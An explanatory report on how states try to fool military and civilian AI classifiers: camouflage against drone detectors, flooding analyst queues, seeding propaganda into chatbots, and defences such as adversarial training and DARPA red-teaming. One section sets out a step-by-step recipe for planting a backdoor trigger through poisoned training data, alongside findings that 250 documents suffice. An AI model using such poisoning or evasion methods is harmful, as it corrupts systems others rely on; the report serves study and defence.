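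Published drone footage will make the striped paint on Russian trucks look less effective than it is. A Ukrainian unit can publish video of a striped truck exploding, but when a drone flies over a striped truck and fails to recognise it, there may be nothing to publish and nobody who knows it happened. Comparing loss rates could also mislead, because Russian units may stripe the trucks that travel the most dangerous roads. Those trucks could then suffer heavier losses than plain ones even if the paint helped.

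### Looking like something else

Khomenko's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* cites the monitoring project Krymskyi Veter on a military Ural truck that appeared in northern Crimea about a week after the stripes became news. The truck had been repainted and modified to resemble a commercial dump truck. The driver reportedly wore civilian clothes, but the truck still had its military number plates. Krymskyi Veter also reported that a Russian command had ordered wider use of civilian vehicles to carry fuel towards Crimea.

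One repainted Ural is a single sighting and does not show that Russia had given up on stripes. But the disguise has two advantages over them. It can fool the operator as well as the software, because most people would also take the vehicle for a civilian dump truck, and it does not depend on a pattern that is new to the model. Retraining is also more dangerous here, because a detector that learns to report military trucks disguised as dump trucks will report real dump trucks too, which endangers civilian drivers. The law on ruses treats posing as a civilian very differently from painting stripes.

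US Marines also used disguise in a peacetime test that is now the best-known story about fooling military AI. The system they tested came from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aimed to give infantry squads AI as "a true partner" (DARPA, 2019). The analyst Paul Scharre tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Futurism, eight Marines spent six days helping to train the system to recognise people, then tried to reach it without being recognised.

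All eight Marines evaded detection. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) repeats the details: two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one stripped a fir tree and walked along disguised as a tree. Phil Root, who managed Squad X, explained that the system had been trained to detect people walking, not somersaulting or hiding in boxes.

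The story is Root's recollection, retold by Scharre, and it doesn't include how often the system detected Marines who walked up to it normally. Futurism cautions that the date is unclear and that the software may have improved since. A modern detector might well be better at detecting the somersaulting Marines. Marines hidden under a box would be harder to detect, because the camera would show only cardboard. A human guard would have wondered why a box was crossing a field, but the system was designed to detect people.

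The Marines had spent six days with the system, so they could guess what it had learned, and they found out at once whether a trick worked. Russia's truck painters probably lack that advantage. A Russian driver who gets through in a striped truck doesn't know whether a drone misread it or no drone came. An army with no better information may keep a useless pattern because of a lucky week, or drop a good one after a single loss. If Russia captured a Hornet with its software intact, it could photograph trucks in different colours and see which ones the detector missed.

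## Which other automated filters do states try to defeat?

States also try to mislead the software that sorts satellite images, radar echoes, computer files and social media posts. The public evidence is most complete for text. Websites linked to Russia have got propaganda into chatbots' answers, although probably less often than the first widely quoted test suggested. There is less evidence about image and signal software because armies rarely publish how often an enemy has fooled theirs.

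### Satellite images

Triage software searches satellite pictures for objects such as aircraft and missile launchers, and puts the most promising pictures at the front of the analysts' queue. US forces have used computer vision in Iraq and Syria to find people and objects of interest, according to AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*.

Printed patterns that can mislead a low-flying drone are of little use against satellites, which cannot resolve them. Good commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so a 2-metre pattern would be only about 7 pixels across. A Tu-95 bomber, which has a 50-metre wingspan, would be about 170 pixels across, and a metre-wide tyre would be about 3. Rows of tyres could therefore change how a wing looks from space, which fits Schuyler Moore's remark about tyres and computer-vision models.

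An enemy can also overload the queue without hiding the real target. Suppose analysts have time for the 200 highest-scoring pictures each day, and a real launcher ranks 150th. If the enemy sets out 60 dummies that all score higher, the launcher drops to 210th and nobody looks at its picture, even though the software recognised it correctly.

Russia's use of tyres and painted bombers is the closest to a confirmed state attempt to defeat imagery software, but both may have been intended to defeat missiles instead. The worst case that AFCEA describes, in which satellite pictures of students in a schoolyard are misread as moving tanks, is hypothetical.

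### Radar and radio signals

A signal classifier identifies a transmitter from measurements such as its frequency, the length of its pulses and the gaps between them. It can tell an air-defence radar from a ship's navigation radar, or recognise the control link of a particular drone. An opponent can try to defeat it by staying silent, imitating another transmitter or using settings that are new to the classifier. In the laboratory, researchers have also used the gradient method that works on images to calculate faint additions to a signal that make a neural network misclassify it. Outside the laboratory, the addition has to work despite noise, echoes and an unknown distance to the receiver, much as a printed pattern has to work despite changes of light and angle.

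In the war in Ukraine, drones controlled through fibre-optic cables give radio detectors no signal to classify, and neither do Molniya drones that fly without transmitting. The cables were introduced to counter jamming, so escaping detection may have been a side benefit. Since 2024, Russia has also sent cheap decoy drones alongside armed ones, some with reflectors that make them look larger on radar. Defenders who can't tell them apart must either use interceptors on decoys or risk ignoring an armed drone.

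These tricks work just as well on a human radar operator. They are good evidence that states use deception to cause signals to be sorted wrongly, but they don't show that any state has exploited a weakness specific to machine learning.

### Malicious files

The oldest antivirus programs compare each file with a list of known malware. Newer ones use a trained model to score each file on features such as the system functions it uses. In principle, an attacker can lower that score with many small changes, as with the photograph of the truck, although a file is harder to alter than a photograph because it has to keep working. But a malware author can often buy the detector and test a file on it before sending it, which Russia's truck painters probably cannot do with a Hornet.

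Alhajjar lists malware detection among the uses of machine learning that such attacks threaten, and AFCEA reports that a team at the US Army Cyber Institute repeatedly demonstrated that deceptive inputs transfer from one model to another. These are research results, and the evidence about real attackers is less specific. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) cites threat reports by Google and OpenAI for the claim that malign actors routinely use AI to repurpose malware, find vulnerabilities and write phishing messages. Repurposed malware may no longer match a stored copy, but that doesn't show that anyone designed the changes to fool a classifier.

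### Coordinated propaganda

Social media platforms that look for covert propaganda usually search for signs of coordination, such as many accounts posting the same text at the same time. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can reword one message thousands of times so that the copies no longer match. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that OpenAI has blocked accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns. The accounts are evidence that propagandists use AI to produce text, but not that the text got past any platform's filter.

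There is better evidence for a simpler trick, which is to repost banned articles at another web address. The European Union has banned outlets such as RT, and a filter that enforces the ban by blocking their addresses will miss the copies. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted by an obscure Azerbaijani site when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. Whoever arranged the reposting, blocking RT's own address did not keep the article out of ChatGPT's answers.

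Propagandists can also overload the people who check stories, much as the 60 dummies overload imagery analysts. Alyukov and colleagues mention a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload, which flooded fact-checkers with requests to debunk stories.

### How data poisoning works

All these tricks deceive a filter that has already been trained. Data poisoning corrupts the training data, which can also leave the model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, so that it misbehaves when it encounters a particular word, phrase or mark but otherwise works normally.

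Take a model that an army trains to sort intercepted messages into "urgent" and "routine".

1. The enemy picks a code word that hardly ever occurs in ordinary messages.
2. It gets some messages containing the word into the training collection, with urgent contents but the label "routine".
3. During training the model learns to link the word with the label. No other message contains the word, so nothing in the data contradicts the link.
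4. The army tests the model on ordinary messages. None of them contains the word, so the model passes.
5. Later the enemy puts the word in its real messages, and the model files them as routine.

Poisoning does not need a trigger. A spammer who marks his own messages as "not spam" uses none, and propaganda meant for chatbots would not need one either, since its makers want it to appear in answers to ordinary questions.

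### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models are an obvious target because they learn from huge amounts of public web text that anyone can add to. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that attackers do not need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, to plant at least one kind of backdoor. Researchers had previously assumed that they did, which would make large models very hard to poison.

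Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters each. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the team tested whether the trained model would also produce gibberish after the phrase. Anthropic explains that the team chose this harmless behaviour partly because it can be measured in a newly trained model, while many other backdoors show only after further training.

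They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each piece of text is hard to predict from what came before. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. It rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion:

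420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035 per cent. The same number of documents therefore worked even when mixed with more than 20 times as much clean text. Under the old assumption of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length to poison the largest model.

Larger models are trained on more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn, and Souly and colleagues suggest that these two effects may offset each other. In an experiment where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

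The study has important limits. Thirteen billion adjustable numbers is small for a current model, and the team did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. More complicated misbehaviour may need more examples. Anthropic also points out that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more examples by making the page longer.

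In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to text planted on other people's web pages when a developer collects and filters those pages for training. The planted text would survive on only a small fraction of one per cent of pages, but across the web that could still be a great many. They then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models came to favour that company too. The usual chat training afterwards removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. About 40 per cent of it remained in the smallest model, and less than 15 per cent in one about ten times as large.

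Getting a chatbot to treat a false story about Ukraine as true may take more than 250 articles. Unlike a trigger phrase, which can be so rare that no clean text contradicts it, a false story has to compete with everything else about the war in the model's training data.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in many languages. The sites, usually called the Pravda network after the Russian word for "truth", only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, linked the network to 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports the group's warning that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than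 people, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

The argument about purpose rests partly on the sites' tiny readership. One of them has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Another piece of evidence is a speech by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Neither is conclusive, because automatic copying and translation are so cheap that someone might produce millions of articles without a clear idea of who would read them, and Dougan had good reason to try to impress the officials.

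Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers either because the model absorbed it in training or because the chatbot found it while searching the web. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, the link is evidence that it found the article in a search, but almost no evidence of what the model learned in training.

The dispute began in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 per cent.

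Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test a month later and published it in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of these used the link to support a false claim.

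Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions about details that few sources other than Pravda had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to "data voids", topics on which reliable information is so scarce that a search returns whatever other material is available. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

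That argument is weaker than it looks, because a groomer would also succeed first where nothing competes with the planted text. Links concentrated in data voids therefore fit both explanations. They also point out that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, whereas a campaign designed to exploit gaps would presumably concentrate on them. Their result is good evidence against a general infection of chatbots, but it can't show what the network's owners intend.

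They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get round safety filters, and for counting a claim as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. The last charge is hard to assess because NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked stories. Their own rate is also fragile because it rests on 13 questions. One more question on which every chatbot repeated the falsehood every time would have raised it from 5 to 12 per cent.

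### What later tests found

Five later studies investigated similar questions with very different methods. Maristany de las Casas wrote neutral, biased and openly hostile questions about the war and counted links to Russian state sources. The British think tank Demos asked five models about claims from a single sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose data voids for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

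| Study | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | Repeated the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, broad and obscure | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | Cited a Russian state source | 18% |
| Demos | Claims of one sanctioned outlet | Supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
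| GDI | Contested claims in data voids | Repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, asked in Russian | Cited a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Agreed with the narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. A chatbot can cite a source in order to refute it, or repeat a claim while warning that only Russia's defence ministry has made it. The two models in GDI's test, Claude and Mistral, both repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of answers. Mistral presented it as true in 48 per cent of those answers and Claude in 28 per cent, or roughly 34 and 20 per cent of all their answers. GDI also asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye. Its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact, so a test that asks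 each question only once can easily mislead.

The wording of the question also matters. In the test by Maristany de las Casas, 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions cited a Russian state source, compared with 24 per cent for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

The choice of questions is a better explanation for why earlier studies exaggerated the problem than their small size, which Greene and Shapiro mainly blame. A small sample makes a rate less certain but does not by itself raise it. Greene and Shapiro's own results also support this explanation, since the rate fell further for ordinary questions about Ukraine. NewsGuard's 33 per cent may fairly describe how ten chatbots handled 15 selected falsehoods in early 2025, but it is not a good estimate of how often ordinary users read Russian propaganda.

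The Latvian study complicates the data-void explanation. Chatbots cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 per cent of their Russian answers, 9.8 per cent of their English ones and 4.0 per cent of their Latvian ones. They did so most often on well-documented topics. The language of the question seems to have mattered more than any lack of information. Citations of these sources also did not increase before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the citations resulted mainly from the chatbots' search methods rather than a coordinated campaign.

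Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations in the Latvian study and two links in the 300 answers that Maristany de las Casas examined. Most of the sources were openly Russian, such as state media and institutions. Pravda's covert sites may still have some influence through intermediaries. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the comments with which users of X add context to posts. One developer considered the threat serious enough to remove Pravda's sites from its training data, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

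A low average also offers little protection against a well-timed fake. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. A new lie creates a data void because, for the first hours or days, nobody has published a rebuttal for the chatbot to find.

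### State media in the training data

The best evidence that a state's text changes what models learn comes from China and involves no secret network. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for passages from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among those mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

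They then trained an open model with 13 billion parameters further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the training had made no difference. In a blind comparison of commercial models' answers to questions about China, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one in 75.3 per cent of cases. The commercial comparison can't prove the cause, because Chinese and English sources differ in many other ways, but the experiment shows that training on such text can produce this kind of effect.

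Newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media more often than the ones in the study did, according to Messing, one of its co-authors. Beijing controls what the domestic press can print, and developers collect the results along with the rest of the Chinese web, so nobody had to design this text to fool a machine. A filter for fake sites or coordinated accounts would not catch it, because the newspapers are real and publish under their own names.

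## Can classifiers be defended, and what does the defence cost?

Engineers can make a classifier harder to fool, but every known defence has drawbacks, and none works against all patterns. The most robust model on a standard test of everyday photographs still misclassifies 38 per cent of them after changes that few people would notice. Printed patterns are a different problem, and defences against them are less developed. An army therefore also needs extra sensors, people who check the results, and a way to retrain its models quickly.

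### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, teaches a model on images that an attack has already altered. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights w to reduce the loss L on each image x with the label y. Adversarial training first searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image:

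choose w to minimise E[max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y)], where no pixel changes by more than ε

E is the average over the training images. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's task, and the minimum outside is the defender's. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits this min-max form to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The training program can't find the worst change exactly, so it approximates that change in several gradient steps. With ten steps per image, it needs about eleven gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one.

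*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 models trained in this way. The table gives the most robust model on each of three standard photograph collections, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The attack is a standard combination of four methods.

| Collection | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
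| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the robust model scores 12 points lower than the best ordinary one when nobody is attacking. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Robust ImageNet models scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same design. If fragile features help models recognise objects, as Ilyas and colleagues found, we should expect some loss, because adversarial training stops the model from using those features.

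Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. If the ordinary ImageNet model fails on every attacked image, the robust model gives more correct answers overall only when more than about 16 per cent of images are attacked. Disguised vehicles might appear in a far smaller share of a drone's images of a road full of civilian traffic, although an army may care more about those few vehicles than about the model's average accuracy.

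Bunzel's newest model dates from 2024, so the table may understate what is now possible. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study from November, still used an ImageNet model with 78.8 per cent accuracy on normal images and about 60 per cent under attack.

These tests allow faint changes to every pixel, whereas someone painting a truck can change only the truck but can make those changes as obvious as they like. The tests also use plain classifiers, but drones need detectors, which have proved hard to protect even against faint changes. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a detector called RobustDet outperformed earlier adversarial training methods, but its average precision was still at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on normal ones.

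Training on patches is also difficult because a patch can be anywhere in the picture. *IPG* (2025) describes calculating a new patch for every training step as impractical for detectors. But a model trained on a limited set of patches may resist only those patches.

### A defence for an army with few labelled pictures

Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, whereas someone who sets up an aerial camera at a new site may have only a few hundred labelled ones. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for a less demanding way to protect car detectors against printed patches on car roofs. Human labellers had already drawn a box around each car, so the program could black out everything outside the boxes and paste a patch of random colours onto the middle of each car. The detector therefore had to learn to recognise partly covered cars without using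 the road or scenery.

A detector trained only on blacked-out pictures might learn that anything not black is a car. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it in three phases, first on ordinary pictures, then on blacked-out ones and finally on a mixture. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on cars without patches. On cars with calculated patches, it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best rival defences, and tests with printed patches also showed a gain.

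The result is encouraging because random patches require few resources and the defender does not have to guess the enemy's pattern. However, the main experiments used a fixed camera above a street, and the attacker's patch was always on the roof, close to where the training patches had been. Recognising a truck painted all over is much harder for a moving drone that sees it from the side.

### Why so many published defences failed

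Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often with attacks designed before the defence existed. The defence may then fail against the first attack designed to defeat it. *Auto-ART* recounts how Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with the four-part attack also used for Bunzel's figures. In most cases, the original tests had overstated accuracy under attack by more than 10 percentage points.

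A common reason is that the defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose the designers of the simple truck classifier with 10,000 pixels round its score to the nearest whole number. A small change to one pixel moves the score by only 0.0002, which the rounding hides, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. The classifier would look very secure in a test. But an attacker can remove the rounding from his own copy, use that copy to calculate which way to change each pixel, and apply the changes against the original. Ten thousand small changes still lower the score by 2.0, so the classifier still misses the truck.

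Defenders also tried compressing images before classifying them, hoping to erase the attacker's faint pattern, but this failed in a similar way. Wang and colleagues note that attackers who knew about the compression broke this defence, and that designers of printed patches make them smooth enough to survive compression anyway.

Other defences look for the patch and cover or repair that part of the picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of these, using patches that hid people from 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 30.7 out of 100. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, and PAD reached 76.1.

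PAD took about 30 seconds per image, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in that time. NutNet took about 0.07 seconds, or 2 metres of flight, although it would probably run more slowly on a drone's small computer.

These are large gains, but the patches were designed to fool only the detector. Zheng and colleagues tried attacks designed to defeat both the detector and the defence, and these substantially bypassed existing defences, though defences with a random element or a more complex model held up relatively well. The 76.5 figure may be a fair estimate against an enemy who doesn't know that the drone has such a defence, but it will be too optimistic once he has captured and studied a drone.

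### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed on a given image, however clever the attacker. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, covers parts of the image with masks. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), these masks are meant to remove the attacker's whole patch even if the defender doesn't know its size, shape or position.

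1. The program makes many copies of the picture and covers a different part of each.
2. It runs an ordinary detector on all of them and combines the results.
3. Wherever the patch is, at least one copy has it fully covered, and in that copy the patch can have no effect.
4. If the detector can find the truck in that copy from whatever remains visible, the defence will report the truck, whatever the pattern on the patch.

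ObjectSeeker could guarantee detection for between 10 and 40 percentage points more objects than earlier certified methods, while its performance on normal pictures fell by only about 1 per cent. But the guarantee covers only a single patch, so it does not apply to a road with three patterned trucks. In *DisPatch* (2025), where most test pictures contained several patches, ObjectSeeker's performance fell significantly. Masking also cannot help with a truck striped from bumper to bumper, because a mask large enough to cover the stripes would hide the truck too.

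Another certified method adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the model's answers. Wang and colleagues call it impractical for detectors because it can need thousands of runs per video frame. *LipSSD* (2026) describes certified defences for object detection as "still at an early stage", and the published results do not suggest that any of them is ready for use in a weapon.

### A second sensor

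A pattern that misleads a camera may not affect a thermal sensor or a radar. Zhang and colleagues at RAND therefore recommended combining sensors. They also suggested running separate models on enlarged and reduced versions of each picture, because a printed pattern is unlikely to work at every scale. If the models give different results, a person can look at the picture.

The benefit depends on how the two cameras' results are combined. Suppose stripes make the ordinary camera miss half of all military trucks, while the thermal camera misses a fifth. Suppose also that their false-alarm rates are 1 and 2 per cent respectively.

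| Rule | Trucks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Report if either camera detects a truck | 10% | About 3% |
| Report only if both do | 60% | 0.02% |

Under the stricter rule, an enemy can hide by fooling only one of the two cameras, so adding the second camera makes hiding easier. Under the looser rule he has to fool both, but the defender gets more false alarms. The figures also hold only if the cameras fail independently, but a thick tree canopy or a heat-blocking net would hide the truck from both at once.

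A trick that fools one sensor can prompt a commander to check with another. Zhang and colleagues added simulated corner reflectors to the tops of military vehicles in radar images. These cheap metal shapes return a strong radar echo, and they cut a radar model's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. But they also appear as bright spots that simple software can find without AI, and a commander could then send a camera to look. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reflectors were a poor choice for anyone trying to hide.

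Extra sensors add weight and cost, which matters more for a drone an army uses by the thousand than for a surveillance aircraft. They can also be deceived, since Chen and colleagues have made patches that mislead thermal detectors. Nobody appears to have shown in the field that one covering can fool an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar at the same time.

### Refusing to decide, and asking a person

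Designers can let a classifier answer "unknown", as well as "truck" or "no truck", when a picture is too different from the training data. The model's confidence score is a poor guide to when to give that answer, because models can give wrong answers high scores on unfamiliar images. A better approach is to compare the features the network extracts from the new picture with those from its training pictures, and to answer "unknown" if the distance is too great.

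Refusal is valuable if the main worry is that a weapon will attack the wrong thing, but it does little to stop targets from escaping, because a drone that refuses to attack a striped truck has done what the painters wanted. Mud, snow and battle damage also make vehicles look unfamiliar, so a cautious setting would cause many refusals that have nothing to do with deception. An attacker who knows about the check can also try to design a pattern that passes it. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can easily evade neural networks trained to spot attacks.

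A classifier that refuses to label suspect pictures is more useful if those pictures go to a person. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argued that attacks on military AI need not be destabilising as long as people remain in or on the loop, because a pattern that fools a model rarely fools a human. He wrote that no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle.

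Danks also explained that this safeguard is limited because surveillance systems collect far more data than people can examine. Some sensors pass on only what their own analysis flags as unusual, so the original picture may no longer exist when somebody wants to check it. Even if it does, there may be no time to look. A human check therefore helps much more against false alarms than against missed targets.

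### From GARD to SABER

DARPA has funded two programmes on this problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), sought defences against broad categories of attack, because existing ones tended to stop only particular attacks. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, gave the example of a sticker that makes software classify a tank as a school bus. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending.

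DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products:

- Armory, a virtual platform for testing defences under repeatable conditions
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes
- a set of deliberately simple defences from Google on which researchers can practise their attacks

Turek said that GARD had also produced state-of-the-art defences, some of which went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. No public measurement shows how well these defences protect a military system. GARD's public products mostly help researchers find out whether a defence works. This is useful because many defences have failed, but it falls short of the guaranteed robustness in the programme's name.

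DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) described the risks to AI on the battlefield as largely unknown, because most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. DARPA therefore started a 24-month programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which puts together a "red team" to attack real systems in realistic conditions, as an enemy would.

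*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain while a red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without a human pilot while the red team tries to make it fail. The red team may combine physical objects, adversarial patterns, hacking and electronic warfare. For example, it could jam the link to the drone's operator and then mislead the software that takes over.

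Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An attacker can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data. The test systems carry more than one kind of sensor. When a potential bidder asked whether defeating one would be enough, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answered that the red team would have to consider effects on several. DARPA also planned to give the team different amounts of information about each system, which should show how much secrecy helps outside a laboratory.

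SABER grades the red team with a score:

R = 1 ÷ (a·P + b·T + c·C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed, so if the attack slows it from 20 to 8 kilometres an hour, P is 0.4. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled so that they can be added together, and the weights a, b and c sum to one. The target is to raise R by 40 per cent between the first and the last experiment of each exercise. A higher R may mean that the attacks do more damage, or only that the team prepares the same attack faster or more cheaply, so P will be a better measure of how vulnerable the vehicle is.

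The contracts are recent. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of $3.9 million to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. If the 24 months began with the BAE award, the drone exercise would start in about March 2027. DARPA appears not to have published any test results, so the best public evidence about defences still comes from academic experiments.

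### Retraining as a race against the painters

Since no defence stops every pattern, an army has to keep updating its detector as new patterns appear. Humphreys says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that any particular paint job would have "a brief shelf life". The paint's protection depends on how quickly one side can change its patterns and the other can update its detector.

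Say that a new pattern works for T days, until the enemy's detector has learned it. Repainting the trucks then takes R days, during which the old pattern is useless. The share of the time for which the trucks have working paint is

T ÷ (T + R)

If the drone's developers take 21 days to learn each new paint pattern and the painters take 7 days to replace it, the paint works 75 per cent of the time. If the developers learn each pattern in 3 days, the share falls to 30 per cent. To get back to 75 per cent, the painters would have to finish the whole job in one day.

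Even when the paint works, it seldom makes a truck invisible. If it lowers the chance of detection from 95 to 60 per cent, faster retraining in this example raises the average chance of detection from about 69 to about 85 per cent. Neither army has published its real figures for T and R.

Most of T may pass before any retraining starts. Zhang and colleagues divide the response to an attack on a military model into three parts. Noticing the attack takes a widely varying amount of time, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Working out a countermeasure then takes days to weeks, and sending a software update takes hours. They draw the same lesson from radar and radio warfare in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and replace it.

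Retraining can work very well. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model further on simulated radar images of vehicles with corner reflectors, its average precision rose from 32 per cent to 56, almost the original 57. However, the reflector was always in the middle of the vehicle, and they did not test the retrained model against an opponent who changed tactics in response.

Drone developers have the advantage of scale, because one software update can reach thousands of drones, while trucks must be painted one by one. If workshops can paint 50 trucks a day and developers retrain the detector to recognise the pattern in 3 days, only 150 trucks will have the pattern by the time it stops working. But the painters can prepare the next design in advance.

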